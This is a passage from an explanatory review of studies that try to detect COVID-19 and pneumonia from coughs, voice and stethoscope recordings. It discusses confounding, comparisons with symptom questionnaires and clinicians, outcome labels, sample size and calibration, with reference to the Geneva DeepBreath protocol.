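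Other researchers can repeat some of this work. *Towards reliable respiratory disease diagnosis based on cough sounds and vision transformers* (2024), for example, uses the same matched pairs as a benchmark. The open version of the data leaves out the recordings of spoken sentences, on which the networks did best, because a voice can identify a person.

### What explains the remaining 0.62

An AUC of 0.62 might reflect a faint sign of the virus or differences that the matching did not remove. The survey asked about fever, fatigue, headache and loss of smell, but the matching did not include them. A tired or feverish person may well sound different when reading a sentence aloud.

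For comparison, Pigoli and colleagues trained a simple model on the participants' details without any sound. It had an AUC of 0.95 on a random test set, far better than the 0.80 of the support vector machine that used sound. On their matched test set of 984 pairs, the two models scored 0.59 and 0.60. If the matching had removed everything useful from the participants' details, the model without sound should have scored close to 0.50. Evidently some useful information remained, and it was about as informative as the recordings. The recordings may have contained different information, but a score of about 0.6 can be explained without a new acoustic sign of COVID-19.

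Budd and colleagues also point out that people who tested positive could have known it when they made their recordings. Someone who has just learned that they are infected might sound worried or record in a bedroom away from their family. Matching on recruitment source does not remove such differences, because infected and uninfected people from Test and Trace had received different results.

Coppock and colleagues looked for hidden confounders in two ways. First, they built a deliberately weak model that could use only the main ways in which uninfected people's recordings differ from one another. They reasoned that this model was too simple to recognise COVID-19, so any recording it classified correctly probably contained some other clue. After they removed the people it classified correctly, the average of SSAST's sensitivity and specificity fell from 59% to 51%. This is weaker evidence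 of confounding than it seems, because removing the people whom one model gets right tends to lower the score of any similar model. When the researchers removed more people, SSAST did worse than guessing.

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. The support vector machine's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55. No infected person's voice was left in the data, so a score above 0.50 suggests that the model was partly using something other than the infection. But a cold might change a voice in a similar way to COVID-19, in which case the replacement would preserve part of a real effect. The researchers call the results of these experiments inconclusive.

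The network that estimates its own uncertainty classified 77% of the sentences in the random test set correctly, and 93% of the fifth with the lowest estimated uncertainty. On the matched test set, accuracy did not rise in this way as estimated uncertainty fell. In a map of SSAST's internal values, infected and uninfected people formed separate clusters in the standard test set, but so did people with and without a cough. In the matched set, only the clusters for cough remained.

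### Comparing sound with a questionnaire

The matched test set is artificial, because infected people ordinarily have more symptoms than uninfected people. Coppock and colleagues therefore also selected participants to resemble the general population. They balanced age and sex, set the share of infected people with symptoms at 65%, and tried three different shares for uninfected people. They then compared SSAST with a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The random forest used symptoms and personal details such as age and smoking. A third model used the same information plus SSAST's score.

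| Uninfected people with symptoms | Sound | Questionnaire | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| 20% | 0.733 | 0.757 | 0.787 |
| 30% | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.761 |

The questionnaire was slightly better than sound in every row. All three models did worse when more uninfected people had symptoms, as they would during a winter with many colds.

Combining sound with the questionnaire gave the best results, and the improvement from 0.757 to 0.787 is far too large to be due to chance. This partly conflicts with the paper's title, which reports "no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers". The title is right that there is no evidence that replacing a questionnaire with sound improves screening, but it is less clear whether adding sound to a questionnaire does. Part of the improvement may be spurious, because the researchers balanced age, sex and symptoms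 in these groups but not recruitment source. The questionnaire model also lacked fever and loss of smell as inputs, so sound may have compensated for questions the researchers could have added.

The UK team repeated the comparison on a version of the Cambridge group's data. The Cambridge group had balanced this version for age and sex but not for symptoms, which 84% of the infected people and 49% of the uninfected people had. With those figures, predicting infection only from whether someone has any symptoms would give an AUC of about 0.68. SSAST also scored 0.68 on the coughs, and the Cambridge group's own network scored 0.66. A model using the full list of symptoms and personal details scored 0.81 (confidence interval 0.76 to 0.86). When the UK team selected people from this dataset to resemble the general population, that model scored 0.79 and the score from sound was 0.68, but the confidence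 intervals overlapped because the test set was small.

Smaller studies, including the hospital study of Sonde Health's voice test, have had similar results. In *Artificial intelligence enabled preliminary diagnosis for COVID-19 from voice cues and questionnaires*, Shimon, Shafat and colleagues (2021) reported 80% accuracy from coughs and vowels and 83% from six questions about symptoms.

Researchers still often balance age and sex but not symptoms. For example, *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Audio Models for COVID-19 Detection* (de Brito, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) left out people who were ill with something else and compared infected people only with healthy people. Its best AUC was 0.82 on one public collection and 0.63 on another. Even the higher figure may reflect only an ability to tell ill people from healthy ones. Newer networks have not brought a large improvement. In *SpeechDx* (2026),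 a set of standard tests for medical speech analysis, no model's confidence interval extended above 0.77 on any of three COVID-19 tasks.

### When a test does more good than harm

Whether a test is worth using depends on how common the infection is and what happens to the people who get each result. Coppock and colleagues combine these in the expected utility, the average benefit per person tested, measured in infections prevented. They give each of the four possible outcomes a value.

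| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Infected and flagged | R − ε |
| Uninfected and flagged | −ε |
| Uninfected and cleared | 0 |
| Infected and cleared | −δ |

R is the number of people an infected person would infect without isolating. The formula assumes that everyone flagged isolates and that isolation prevents all these infections. ε is the harm of isolating one person, including lost work or schooling, relative to the harm of one infection. If ε is 0.02, isolating 50 people is as bad as one infection. δ is the number of extra infections caused by someone becoming less careful after a false all-clear.

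If u₁₁ is the value for infected people who are flagged, u₀₁ for infected people who are cleared, u₁₀ for uninfected people who are flagged and u₀₀ for uninfected people who are cleared, and π is the share of people infected, then

EU = π[(u₁₁ − u₀₁) × sensitivity + u₀₁] + (1 − π)[(u₀₀ − u₁₀) × specificity + u₁₀].

With the values in the table, this becomes

EU = π[(R − ε + δ) × sensitivity − δ] − (1 − π) × ε × (1 − specificity).

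Suppose that 2% of people are infected, the sensitivity and specificity are both 0.7, each correct alarm prevents one infection, and false reassurance does no harm (δ = 0). If isolation costs 0.02,

EU = 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.7 − 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0078.

If it costs 0.2,

EU = 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.7 − 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.0476.

Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 20 of them are infected. The test flags 14 of the infected people and 294 of the 980 uninfected people, so 308 people isolate, which prevents 14 infections. If isolating one person does as much harm as 0.02 infections, isolating all 308 does as much harm as about 6 infections, and the net benefit is about 8 infections prevented. If isolating one person does as much harm as 0.2 infections, the total harm is equivalent to about 62 infections, about 48 more than the test prevents, so it would be better not to test anyone.

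The test breaks even when the harm of isolating one person is 14/308, or about 0.045, which is the positive predictive value. In general, when δ is zero, testing has a net benefit only if the harm of isolating one person is less than R times the positive predictive value. At a site where 20% of people are infected, the same test would have a positive predictive value of 37%, so it would be worth using even if that harm were 0.2. False reassurance always lowers the net benefit. If each of the six missed people caused a quarter of an extra infection, the net benefit in the first example would fall from 8 to about 6.

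When Coppock and colleagues applied the formula to their models, adding sound to the questionnaire helped for some combinations of prevalence, R and ε but not for others. Whether it helps also depends on value judgements that people will disagree about, such as how many days of missed school are as bad as one infection. A health service would have to make these judgements before choosing a threshold.

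### Does matching remove real information?

One objection to matching on symptoms is that the disease causes them. If 80% of infected people and 40% of uninfected people at a clinic had a cough, a program that detected only coughing would have an AUC of 0.70. It would provide real information about who is infected, but matching on cough would reduce its AUC to 0.50. The matched figure of 0.62 is therefore not an estimate of how accurate SSAST would be in the general population.

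Coppock and colleagues reply that people know whether they have a cough, and that asking them is easier than inferring it from a recording. In their view, a useful acoustic sign would have to be caused by COVID-19, be something people cannot report themselves, and be common in infected people but rare in others. They accept that sound could still be useful when nobody can ask questions, as in passive monitoring, or when people have a reason to lie, as a traveller might if they need a negative result to board a plane.

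This reply is convincing for a test that people would take after answering a few questions, as they usually do at a test site. The matching was also fairly coarse, which favoured the programs. Two people who both ticked "cough" could have very different coughs, and a network could use the difference. If COVID-19 caused a distinctive cough, the matched AUC for coughs should have been well above 0.58.

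The people in the matched test set were also fairly similar to those at a test site. In both halves of the set, 93% had symptoms. At least 743 of the 907 infected people came from Test and Trace, since only 164 infected people had joined through REACT-1 by then. The comparison was therefore mostly between people with and without COVID-19 who had felt ill and sought a test. For a site like the ones in Geneva, 0.62 is probably a better guide than the 0.73 from the simulated general population.

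### Phones are not stethoscopes

The UK study used no stethoscope recordings. A phone picks up sound from the mouth and the room and is unlikely to record a faint crackle at the base of a lung. Participants recorded themselves breathing out with a short, forceful "ha", whereas a doctor listens to slow, deep breaths in and out. Budd and colleagues write that the clinical value of breathing sounds recorded without a stethoscope has not been established. The participants were also well enough to complete an online survey, so few are likely to have had severe pneumonia. The study therefore did not test lung auscultation or whether recordings can predict who will become seriously ill.

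A stethoscope could in principle detect a sign that meets the researchers' second condition, because patients cannot hear the crackles in their own lungs. A program that found early pneumonia in people who reported only a cough would provide information that no questionnaire could. Matching on symptoms would remove part of this signal, since pneumonia also makes people breathless, but some could remain because equally breathless people can have lungs in quite different condition.

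The UK results are still a reason for caution about the Geneva study. A stethoscope on the back also records coughs and fast breathing, and a network will use these if they help predict the swab result. A good AUC would not show that the network was using lung sounds unless the team took symptoms into account.

### The seven recommendations and the Geneva protocol

Coppock and colleagues end with seven recommendations for future studies. These are a useful checklist, although the Geneva team could not have followed them because it published its protocol almost two years before the preprint appeared.

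| Recommendation | Does the Geneva protocol meet it? |
|---|---|
| Collect and share details of participants and recruitment | Largely, for collection: age, sex, symptoms and medical history, but no other diagnoses for controls |
| Measure recruitment bias and control for it | Partly: it compares the groups but plans no matching or adjustment of the program's results |
| Plan recruitment so that matching is possible | Partly: the screening sites suit this well, but the ward patients have no uninfected counterparts |
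| Measure what the program adds to standard methods | No |
| Test the program in the setting where people would use it | Largely, if the team reports the screening sites separately |
| Calculate the expected utility | No |
| Repeat the study elsewhere | No |

One advantage of the Geneva design over the UK study is that staff at the screening sites take the swab and record the lungs at enrolment. Patients do not yet know the result, so it cannot affect how they breathe.

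The missing comparison with a questionnaire would be the easiest gap to fill, because the team will have everyone's symptoms anyway. Glangetas and colleagues ask the clinicians in their study to judge the recordings both with and without this information. They could do the same with DeepBreath by training one model on symptoms, age and sex, and another on the same information plus the sound. The difference in accuracy between the two would show how much the sound adds. This would require only some extra computing time.

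Matching would also be easier than in the UK, because the Geneva team expects about four uninfected people for every infected one. But the study is small. If the team could match all 200 infected people and test the program on every pair, an AUC of 0.62 would have a confidence interval of about 0.56 to 0.67. If the team set aside a fifth of the patients for testing, there would be only about 40 pairs and the interval would be 0.50 to 0.74, so a signal as weak as the one in the UK study would be hard to distinguish from guessing. An AUC of 0.80, roughly what the Geneva team hoped for, would have an interval of about 0.70 to 0.90 even with 40 pairs.

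## Comparisons with clinicians who listen to the same recordings

The UK researchers compared sound with a questionnaire, while the Geneva team planned to compare its deep learning model with doctors who would listen to the same recordings without knowing the patients' outcomes.

### The planned baseline in Geneva

Glangetas and colleagues wanted listeners of every rank, from residents (doctors in specialist training) to professors and lung specialists. The clinicians would first label recordings as infected or not infected, then use recordings from infected people only to judge how severe each illness would become. They would do both tasks with and without information about the patient's symptoms and personal details.

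This would show how much the details help a doctor who already has the recording. The clinicians would also have to judge some patients from the details alone to show how much the recording adds, which matters more at a test site, where the doctor already knows the details.

The protocol does not specify how many clinicians and recordings to include, or whether a clinician would hear one recording per patient or all six. The comparison would be unfair if DeepBreath used all six and the clinicians heard only one.

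The planned use of the AUC could also put the clinicians at a disadvantage. For yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, whereas a program's finely graded scores can raise its AUC further by ranking people correctly within the "yes" and "no" groups. Suppose a program has an AUC of 0.80 and its scores follow bell curves of equal width in infected and uninfected people. With the best threshold, its sensitivity and specificity would both be about 72%. A clinician with the same sensitivity and specificity would have an AUC of 0.72 and appear to be worse. The team could avoid this by asking clinicians to rate their confidence on a scale, or by comparing yes-or-no answers from both.

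To measure how far the clinicians agree with one another, the team planned to use kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two clinicians label 100 recordings.

| | Second: infected | Second: not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: infected | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First: not infected | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose two clinicians agree on 80 of 100 recordings, and each answers "infected" 20% of the time. Two people answering at random at those rates would agree on 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. In *Feasibility and Acceptability of Pediatric Smartphone Lung Auscultation by Parents*, three experts had 91% agreement on whether physicians' recordings contained abnormal sounds, but their kappa was only 0.60. Kappa doesn't measure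 whether anyone is right, since two clinicians who made all the same mistakes would have a kappa of 1.

Finally, experts would agree on labels such as "wheeze" or "crackle", and the team would compare these labels with groups found by k-means, a method that groups recordings without using the labels. K-means treats each recording as a point in space and places k centres among the points. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The team would try several values of k and choose the one beyond which extra groups bring little improvement. If most recordings labelled "crackle" fell into one group, the label would correspond to a measurable pattern. If they were scattered, the experts might be inconsistent, or the groups might reflect bigger differences, such as loudness or where on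 the chest the recording was made.

### Thirty-six clinicians and 24 recordings

The Geneva results seem to be unpublished, so the closest substitute is a study from the Cambridge group behind the COVID-19 app. In *Evaluating Listening Performance for COVID-19 Detection by Clinicians and Machine Learning*, Han, Montagna and colleagues (2023) asked 36 clinicians with experience of COVID-19 or other respiratory illnesses to judge 24 people, half of them infected, from phone recordings of breathing, coughs and speech. The study compared the clinicians with the careful version of the group's network, which had an AUC of 0.71.

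The network classified 19 of the 24 people correctly, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 83%. The best clinician, a lung specialist from a COVID-19 clinic, classified 17 correctly. The clinicians averaged exactly 12, the number expected from guessing. The best clinician's score could easily be luck. If 36 people guessed by tossing coins, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of them got 17 or more right.

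The network's lead over the best clinician is also uncertain, because it was only two recordings. On a larger test set of 200 people, the same network had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 69%. At that accuracy, it would get about 16 of 24 recordings right, and would get 19 or more right about one time in seven. Han and colleagues also list personal details for the 24 people. Calling everyone who reported a cough "infected" would have been right 16 times, more often than all but one of the clinicians.

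The clinicians hardly agreed, with an overall kappa of 0.14 and an average of 0.16 for pairs. Yet the highest kappa for a pair was 1.0, so at least two clinicians gave identical answers to all 24 recordings. This is unlikely by chance when agreement was otherwise so low. The clinicians were supposed to work independently, and if some of them conferred, the study had fewer than 36 independent listeners.

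The network had its own weakness with asthma. It misclassified four of the five people who had it, but only one of the other 19. Its confidence was about the same when it was wrong as when it was right.

Han and colleagues then tested whether clinicians and the network would do better together. They formed random committees of clinicians 10,000 times and had each committee vote, giving more weight to more confident members. The best committees of three or four clinicians got 19 right, the same as the network. Adding the network to the best committees of five or six raised the score to 21, with a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 92%.

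This is weak evidence for teamwork, because the researchers picked the best committees by their scores on the same 24 recordings. Even if every member tossed a coin, one or two of 10,000 committees would be expected to get at least 21 right. Adding the network helped the average committee, especially a small one, but adding a more accurate member to a group that is close to guessing would usually help.

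### Agreeing with experts and being right about the disease

Han and colleagues checked both the program and the clinicians against reported COVID-19 test results. Other studies use expert listeners' judgement as the correct answer, so a program cannot score better than the experts, because every disagreement counts as its mistake.

In *Performance of an artificial intelligence algorithm for interpreting lung sounds from children*, Hoekstra, Chagomerana and colleagues (2025) tested a program at a hospital in Malawi by comparing it with physicians who listened to the same recordings. They recorded lung sounds at six places on the chest in children under five with severe pneumonia. Two trained physicians labelled each recording as normal or abnormal, and up to two others settled disagreements. The program analysed only recordings that the panel considered clear enough to interpret, which left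 95 children.

For single recordings, the program had a sensitivity of 80.3% and a specificity of 87.2% compared with the panel. Per child, the figures were 96.3% and 66.7%. They differ because one abnormal recording was enough to classify a child as abnormal, which gives a program more chances both to detect a problem and to raise a false alarm. The per-child specificity is very imprecise (38% to 88%) because the panel considered only 15 children normal.

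The program and the panel agreed on 87 of the 95 children, or 91.6%. But each classified more than 80% of the children as abnormal, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67. Hoekstra and colleagues also give an adjusted kappa of 0.83, which they describe as "almost perfect", but this version sets chance agreement at 50% regardless of how common abnormal sounds are.

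None of these figures measures how well the program detects pneumonia. All the children had pneumonia according to the World Health Organization's criteria, which rely on signs such as laboured breathing and low blood oxygen. The program and the panel both called ten of them normal, and the study counts those answers as correct. The study also included no children without pneumonia, so it could not measure how often the program would wrongly report the disease.

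An earlier study with a similar panel shows how much accuracy against a panel can differ from accuracy against a diagnosis. *Listening panel agreement and characteristics of lung sounds digitally recorded from children* (McCollum, Park and colleagues, 2017) compared children who had severe pneumonia with other children from the same communities in Africa and Asia. The panel heard abnormal sounds in 62.0% of the children with pneumonia and 15.1% of the others. A program that copied the panel perfectly would therefore have 100% sensitivity and specificity against the panel, but 62% sensitivity and 85% specificity for severe pneumonia.

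The panel's labels were not very consistent either. The first two listeners agreed 74.9% of the time on whether a child with pneumonia sounded normal (kappa 0.45). When listeners heard the same recording again at least three months later, they gave the same answer in only 80.8% of cases. Adding listeners to settle disagreements should remove some of these errors, but the panel would still miss any disease that none of them can hear.

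The clearest evidence comes from *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds* (Akbasli and Serin, 2026), which trained a program on both kinds of label, using recordings of 736 children at a hospital in Shanghai. Physicians had marked 19,693 sounds and labelled them as normal or as crackles, wheezes and so on. The program had an AUC of 0.95 for distinguishing normal from abnormal sounds, but only 0.58 for distinguishing pneumonia, airway diseases and everything else. It chose the right disease group for 44% of the sounds, whereas always answering "pneumonia" would have been right for 62%.

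That accuracy figure slightly understates the program's performance, because Akbasli and Serin designed it to give extra weight to the rarer groups. Without this, its accuracy was 60%, still slightly below the simple rule. Combining each child's sounds didn't help much either, giving an AUC of 0.60. The program had learned to label crackles as doctors do, but that was of little use for identifying the disease.

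It is not always clear which label is closer to the truth. In *Physiologically Informed Digital Auscultation for Pneumonia Detection in Long-term Care Residents*, Rasmussen, Zaslavsky and colleagues (2026) trained programs on recordings of 185 people aged 80 or over in a Japanese nursing home. Programs trained on a radiologist's reading of the X-ray matched that reading in 78.3% of cases, while those trained on the clinicians' diagnoses matched the diagnoses in 71.1%. Rasmussen and colleagues conclude that X-ray labels are more reliable. They may be right, but the closer match shows only that the sounds follow the X-ray more closely than the diagnosis, and the difference is only about 13 people.

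The Geneva diagnostic arm avoids most of this difficulty because it judges the program against swab results, which do not depend on anyone's hearing. The program could therefore classify a patient correctly even if every doctor misclassified them.

### What beating doctors would prove

If DeepBreath did beat the Geneva clinicians on sound alone, that might not be very impressive, because doctors are not very good at diagnosis by stethoscope even when they are with the patient. In the studies that Arts and colleagues pooled, many of which had a high risk of bias, doctors detected only a third of pneumonia cases, with a specificity of 87%.

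By these figures, listening changes the estimated odds of pneumonia only a little. If 20% of the patients at a clinic have pneumonia, abnormal sounds raise a patient's probability of having it to about 39%, and normal sounds lower it to about 16%. Auscultation did much better at detecting air or blood around the lung after a chest injury, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, so its value depends heavily on the condition the clinician is listening for.

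Arts and colleagues write that abnormal sounds alone cannot establish a diagnosis of pneumonia, and recommend an X-ray when doctors need to be certain. *Longitudinal Multimodal Assessment in Severe Pneumonia*, a review from November 2026, also recommends treating auscultation as a clue. Doctors combine it with the patient's history, temperature, oxygen level and other tests, none of which they have in a listening test.

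COVID-19 suits such a comparison even less, because doctors diagnosed it with a swab rather than by listening. Most of the Cambridge clinicians had worked on COVID-19 wards, but none had been trained to recognise the infection from phone recordings, whereas the network had been trained on 1,162 labelled samples. A fairer comparison would at least let the clinicians practise on labelled examples first.

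Any program that does slightly better than chance will beat doctors who are guessing. The Cambridge network outperformed all 36 clinicians but would still be a poor replacement for a swab test. With the accuracy it had on 200 people, it would miss 70 of the 200 infected people at the imaginary test site of 1,000 and wrongly flag 248 of the 800 others. Only about a third of the people it flagged would be infected.

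These comparisons are still worth running. If clinicians do no better than chance on recordings from which a program can predict the swab result, the recordings contain information the clinicians are missing. That information may come from the disease, and the program could then offer something new. Barrett, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI-powered digital stethoscopes*, hope for this in tuberculosis, where programs might detect lung sounds too faint or unspecific for people to recognise. One such program had a sensitivity of 76.7% and a specificity of 50.0% when tested in four countries. Barrett and colleagues cite no test of doctors on the same recordings, so it is unclear whether the program detected anything a good listener would have missed.

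The information may also come from a recording cue, such as a faint hum or a missing band of high frequencies. Doctors listen for signs of disease and would probably ignore such a cue, so a program that uses it could easily outperform them. A large lead over clinicians is therefore a reason to audit the data as well as a reason for optimism. Clinicians can help with the audit by listening again to the recordings that only the program classified correctly.

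In Geneva, comparing the program with doctors would be more informative on the severity task than on predicting swab results. Doctors would do better at the severity task because crackles are more common in severe pneumonia and they have some experience of judging how ill a patient is. The team would also need far more than 24 recordings, since an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points with 24 recordings and about 6 with 200. Even if the program clearly outperformed the doctors, the team would need a trial to find out whether doctors make better decisions when they have its result.

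## Prospective cohorts: predicting which patients get worse

A swab can show that someone has COVID-19, but not how ill they will become. Lung sounds seem to follow the severity of the pneumonia more closely than the presence of the virus, so predicting severity may be the more promising use for DeepBreath. The team planned the severity arm of the Geneva study as a prospective cohort, in which staff would record infected people's lung sounds and find out afterwards who got worse.

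In a prospective cohort, staff record patients before anyone knows the outcome, so the outcome cannot affect how they make the recording. Patients who will have mild or severe disease are also recorded in the same room with the same stethoscope. If researchers instead compared patients in intensive care with people recovering at home, a network could tell the groups apart by the sound of the ventilator. Consecutive recruitment also includes the many patients who are neither clearly well nor clearly ill, in their natural proportions, so researchers can calculate predictive values directly, without the correction that a case-control sample needs.

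A prospective cohort does not remove confounders such as age. Older people are more likely to become seriously ill, but the doctor already knows the patient's age. Following patients over time also helps only if the outcome is a good measure of how ill they became.

### How the protocol grades severity

Glangetas and colleagues use different rules for infected people from the screening sites and for those already on a ward.

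| What happens | Recruited at a screening site | Recruited on a ward |
|---|---|---|
| No admission within 7 days of enrolment | Mild | Does not apply |
| In hospital, but no intensive care or death | Moderate, if admitted within 7 days | Went home without getting worse |
| Intensive care or death | Severe, if admitted within 7 days | Got worse |

The protocol does not explain how the two outcomes for ward patients fit with the three grades for everyone else. This matters because the planned program has only two classes, people who recover at home and people who are hospitalised or die. Ward patients are already in the second class when they are recorded, so their data lack the main advantage of a cohort, which is that the recording comes before the outcome. If half of the second class came from the wards, a program that recognised only the sound of a ward would have an AUC of 0.75.

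Follow-up is also uneven, because the team planned to follow ward patients until they went home, moved to intensive care or died, but people from screening sites for only seven days. Someone from a screening site who went into hospital on day 8 would therefore count as mild. This could happen fairly often, since COVID-19 tends to worsen in the second week of illness and many people seek a test within a day or two of their first symptoms. The seven-day limit also fits badly with the 14-day rule for infection, because a person whose swab turned positive on day 10 would join the infected group after their severity had already been graded.

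Excluding patients already in intensive care makes sense for a program meant to predict who will go there. But the ward group then lacks the patients who deteriorated fastest, because they had left the ward before staff could enrol them.

### When doctors' decisions become the label

Hospital admission depends partly on how ill a patient is and partly on a doctor's decision, which the doctor may make after listening to the patient's lungs. Suppose that 50 of 200 infected people have crackles, and that crackles are unrelated to who will get worse. Doctors still find crackles worrying, and admit 40% of the people who have them and 10% of the rest.

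| | Admitted | Sent home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crackles | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| No crackles | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 35 | 165 | 200 |

A program that detected only crackles would flag 57% of the patients who were admitted and clear 82% of those sent home, for an AUC of 0.69. It would have learned to predict the doctors' decisions and nothing about the disease, so a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would be automating its existing practice.

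Admission also depends on how many beds are free. During a surge, doctors may send home patients whom they would have admitted a month earlier, so equally ill patients can get different labels. A combined outcome of intensive care or death is a better target for prediction because it depends less on one doctor's first impression. It still involves judgement, since doctors may decide that intensive care would not help a very frail patient. Counting deaths covers some of these cases, but a frail patient who recovers on the ward will be labelled as less ill than a younger one with the same pneumonia who went to intensive care.

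Treatment can hide the severity of an illness. In Wuhan, Zhang and colleagues heard wheezing in a severely ill woman and relieved it with steroids and asthma drugs. A critically ill man had fine crackles that gradually disappeared after suction and hormone treatment, and he survived. A network trained on many such patients might learn that wheezes and fine crackles are signs of low risk. That link would hold only while doctors kept noticing these sounds and treating the patients who had them. If doctors relied on the program instead, its low-risk predictions could become dangerous.

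No outcome avoids this problem entirely, but the Geneva team could reduce it. Doctors could write down why they admitted each patient, and the staff making the recordings could withhold the recordings from the treating doctors. The team could also add a measured outcome, such as blood oxygen falling below a fixed level within 14 days.

Only hospital patients would be recorded more than once, so having more than one set of recordings shows that a patient was admitted. To predict admission, the team should therefore use only the recording from the screening site. The later recordings could be used to predict other outcomes, such as whether a ward patient will need intensive care in the next two days. Glangetas and colleagues plan to align these recordings by the time since symptoms began, which is sensible because a patient's lungs may sound quite different on day 3 and day 12 of the illness.

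### Where the figure of 1,000 comes from

Glangetas and colleagues based the sample size on the earlier, unpublished comparison of 40 pneumonia patients with 40 healthy controls, which used eight recordings per person. They assumed that 40 severe and 40 non-severe COVID-19 patients would allow a similar result, an AUC above 0.80 with "10% variability". They expected 20% of infected people to be severe, so they needed 200 infected people. They also expected 20% of the people tested to be infected, so they needed to test 1,000.

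Each step is doubtful. Telling mild from severe COVID-19 is probably harder than telling pneumonia from healthy lungs, and the Geneva patients would have only six recordings each. The 20% figure for severe cases comes from a study of 10,021 patients already admitted to German hospitals, which cannot show what share of infected people need admission. The protocol also gives a more recent figure for positive tests, 11.4% in November 2020. At that rate, 1,000 people at the screening sites would include about 114 infected people, of whom about 23 would become severe cases.

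The definition of "severe" also changes, from hospital admission in the sample-size calculation to intensive care or death in the table of outcomes. If a quarter of the admitted patients needed intensive care or died, 200 infected people would include 40 admissions but only 10 severe cases by the second definition. Recruiting on the wards would bring in more severe cases, but with the problems described above.

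Even 40 severe cases would give an imprecise answer. If the program detected 32 of them, its sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 92%. It might miss one severe case in twelve or almost one in three. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, recommend an interval no more than 10 percentage points wide, or 5 points either way. Their formula for the number of patients is

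N = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × φ),

where φ is the share of patients who have the outcome and SE is the standard error, here 0.10/(2 × 1.96), or 0.0255. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and φ of 0.20, the team would need about 1,230 infected people, 246 of them severe. The table shows how many people it would have to enrol at the screening sites for different numbers of severe cases, if 20% of infected people were severe.

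| Severe cases | Interval for a sensitivity of 80% | People to enrol if 20% are infected | People to enrol if 11.4% are infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 64% to 96% | 575 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 68% to 92% | 1,000 | 1,750 |
| 100 | 72% to 88% | 2,500 | 4,400 |
| 246 | 75% to 85% | 6,150 | 10,800 |

These intervals apply only if the team tests on all 40 severe cases. If it used four fifths of the patients for training, only eight severe cases would remain for testing, and each missed case would lower the sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points. With cross-validation, the team could still test on all 40.

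A larger study was possible. The Geneva hospitals were testing around 4,900 people a week in the group that Glangetas and colleagues wanted to recruit, and the team expected half of them to agree. At 2,450 a week, 1,750 people would have been available in a few days. Finding staff to record them all would have been harder.

### Calibration

Doctors who have to decide whether to send someone home need to know that person's risk. A program is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 20 of every 100 people given a risk of 20% get worse, and likewise at every other level. In the notation of *Model-Based ROC Curve*,

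P(Y = 1 | π* = p) = p,

where π* is the predicted risk and Y = 1 means that the person gets worse.

The AUC does not measure whether predicted risks are accurate, because it depends only on how the program ranks people. If a program's accurate predictions were all halved, its AUC would stay the same. But a hospital that admitted everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would send home people whose true risk was almost 20%.

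Training on equal numbers of severe and non-severe cases, as the Geneva sample-size calculation assumes, can cause a similar error in the other direction. The expected odds of severe illness among infected people are 1 to 4, but in a balanced training set they are 1 to 1, so the program would learn odds four times too high. It would estimate a 50% risk for a patient whose true risk is 20%, and a 17% risk for one whose true risk is 5%. Dividing the predicted odds by four corrects this if the true share of severe cases is known. Researchers would also have to convert DeepBreath's output into a risk, because a support vector machine gives a distance from a boundary. The protocol includes neither this conversion nor any check of calibration.

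One common check compares the number of people who got worse with the number the program predicted. Another is the calibration slope, which shows whether the predictions are too extreme. Researchers fit the equation

log odds of getting worse = a + b × predicted log odds,

and b is the slope, ideally 1. Models that have partly memorised their training data usually have a slope below 1 on new patients. If b were 0.5 and a were 0, people with a predicted risk of 90% would really have a risk of 75%, and people with a predicted risk of 10% would have one of 25%.

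Measuring calibration takes many patients. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show this with a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will need breathing support or critical care, or die. They simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients, about 43 of whom got worse. Among people with a predicted risk below 5%, the measured risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across studies. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%. The Geneva study would have twice as many infected patients but slightly fewer severe cases, so it could easily make a well-calibrated program look badly calibrated, or a badly calibrated one look good.

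Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset and tested six published models on them. They recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues now prefer to calculate the sample size for each model and setting. For the COVID-19 model, they calculated that validation needed 949 patients, 408 of whom would get worse. Measuring the AUC alone would require 347 patients, but measuring the calibration slope requires all 949. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* explains that a simpler model would not reduce the size of a validation study, because the study only tests predictions that the model already makes.

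These numbers are for testing a finished model, but the Geneva team also had to train one. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose the size of a training set for any kind of model. Researchers start with a reference model that they treat as the truth, use it to simulate many training sets of a given size, and train a new model on each. They then measure how much worse the new models are than the reference. They might choose the smallest size at which at least 90% of the new models have a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1. This would have been difficult for lung sounds in 2020, and still would be now, because the simulation needs a realistic set of recordings and a plausible guess at how they relate to the outcome, both of which a pilot study could supply.

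### COVID-19 patients whom researchers recorded and followed

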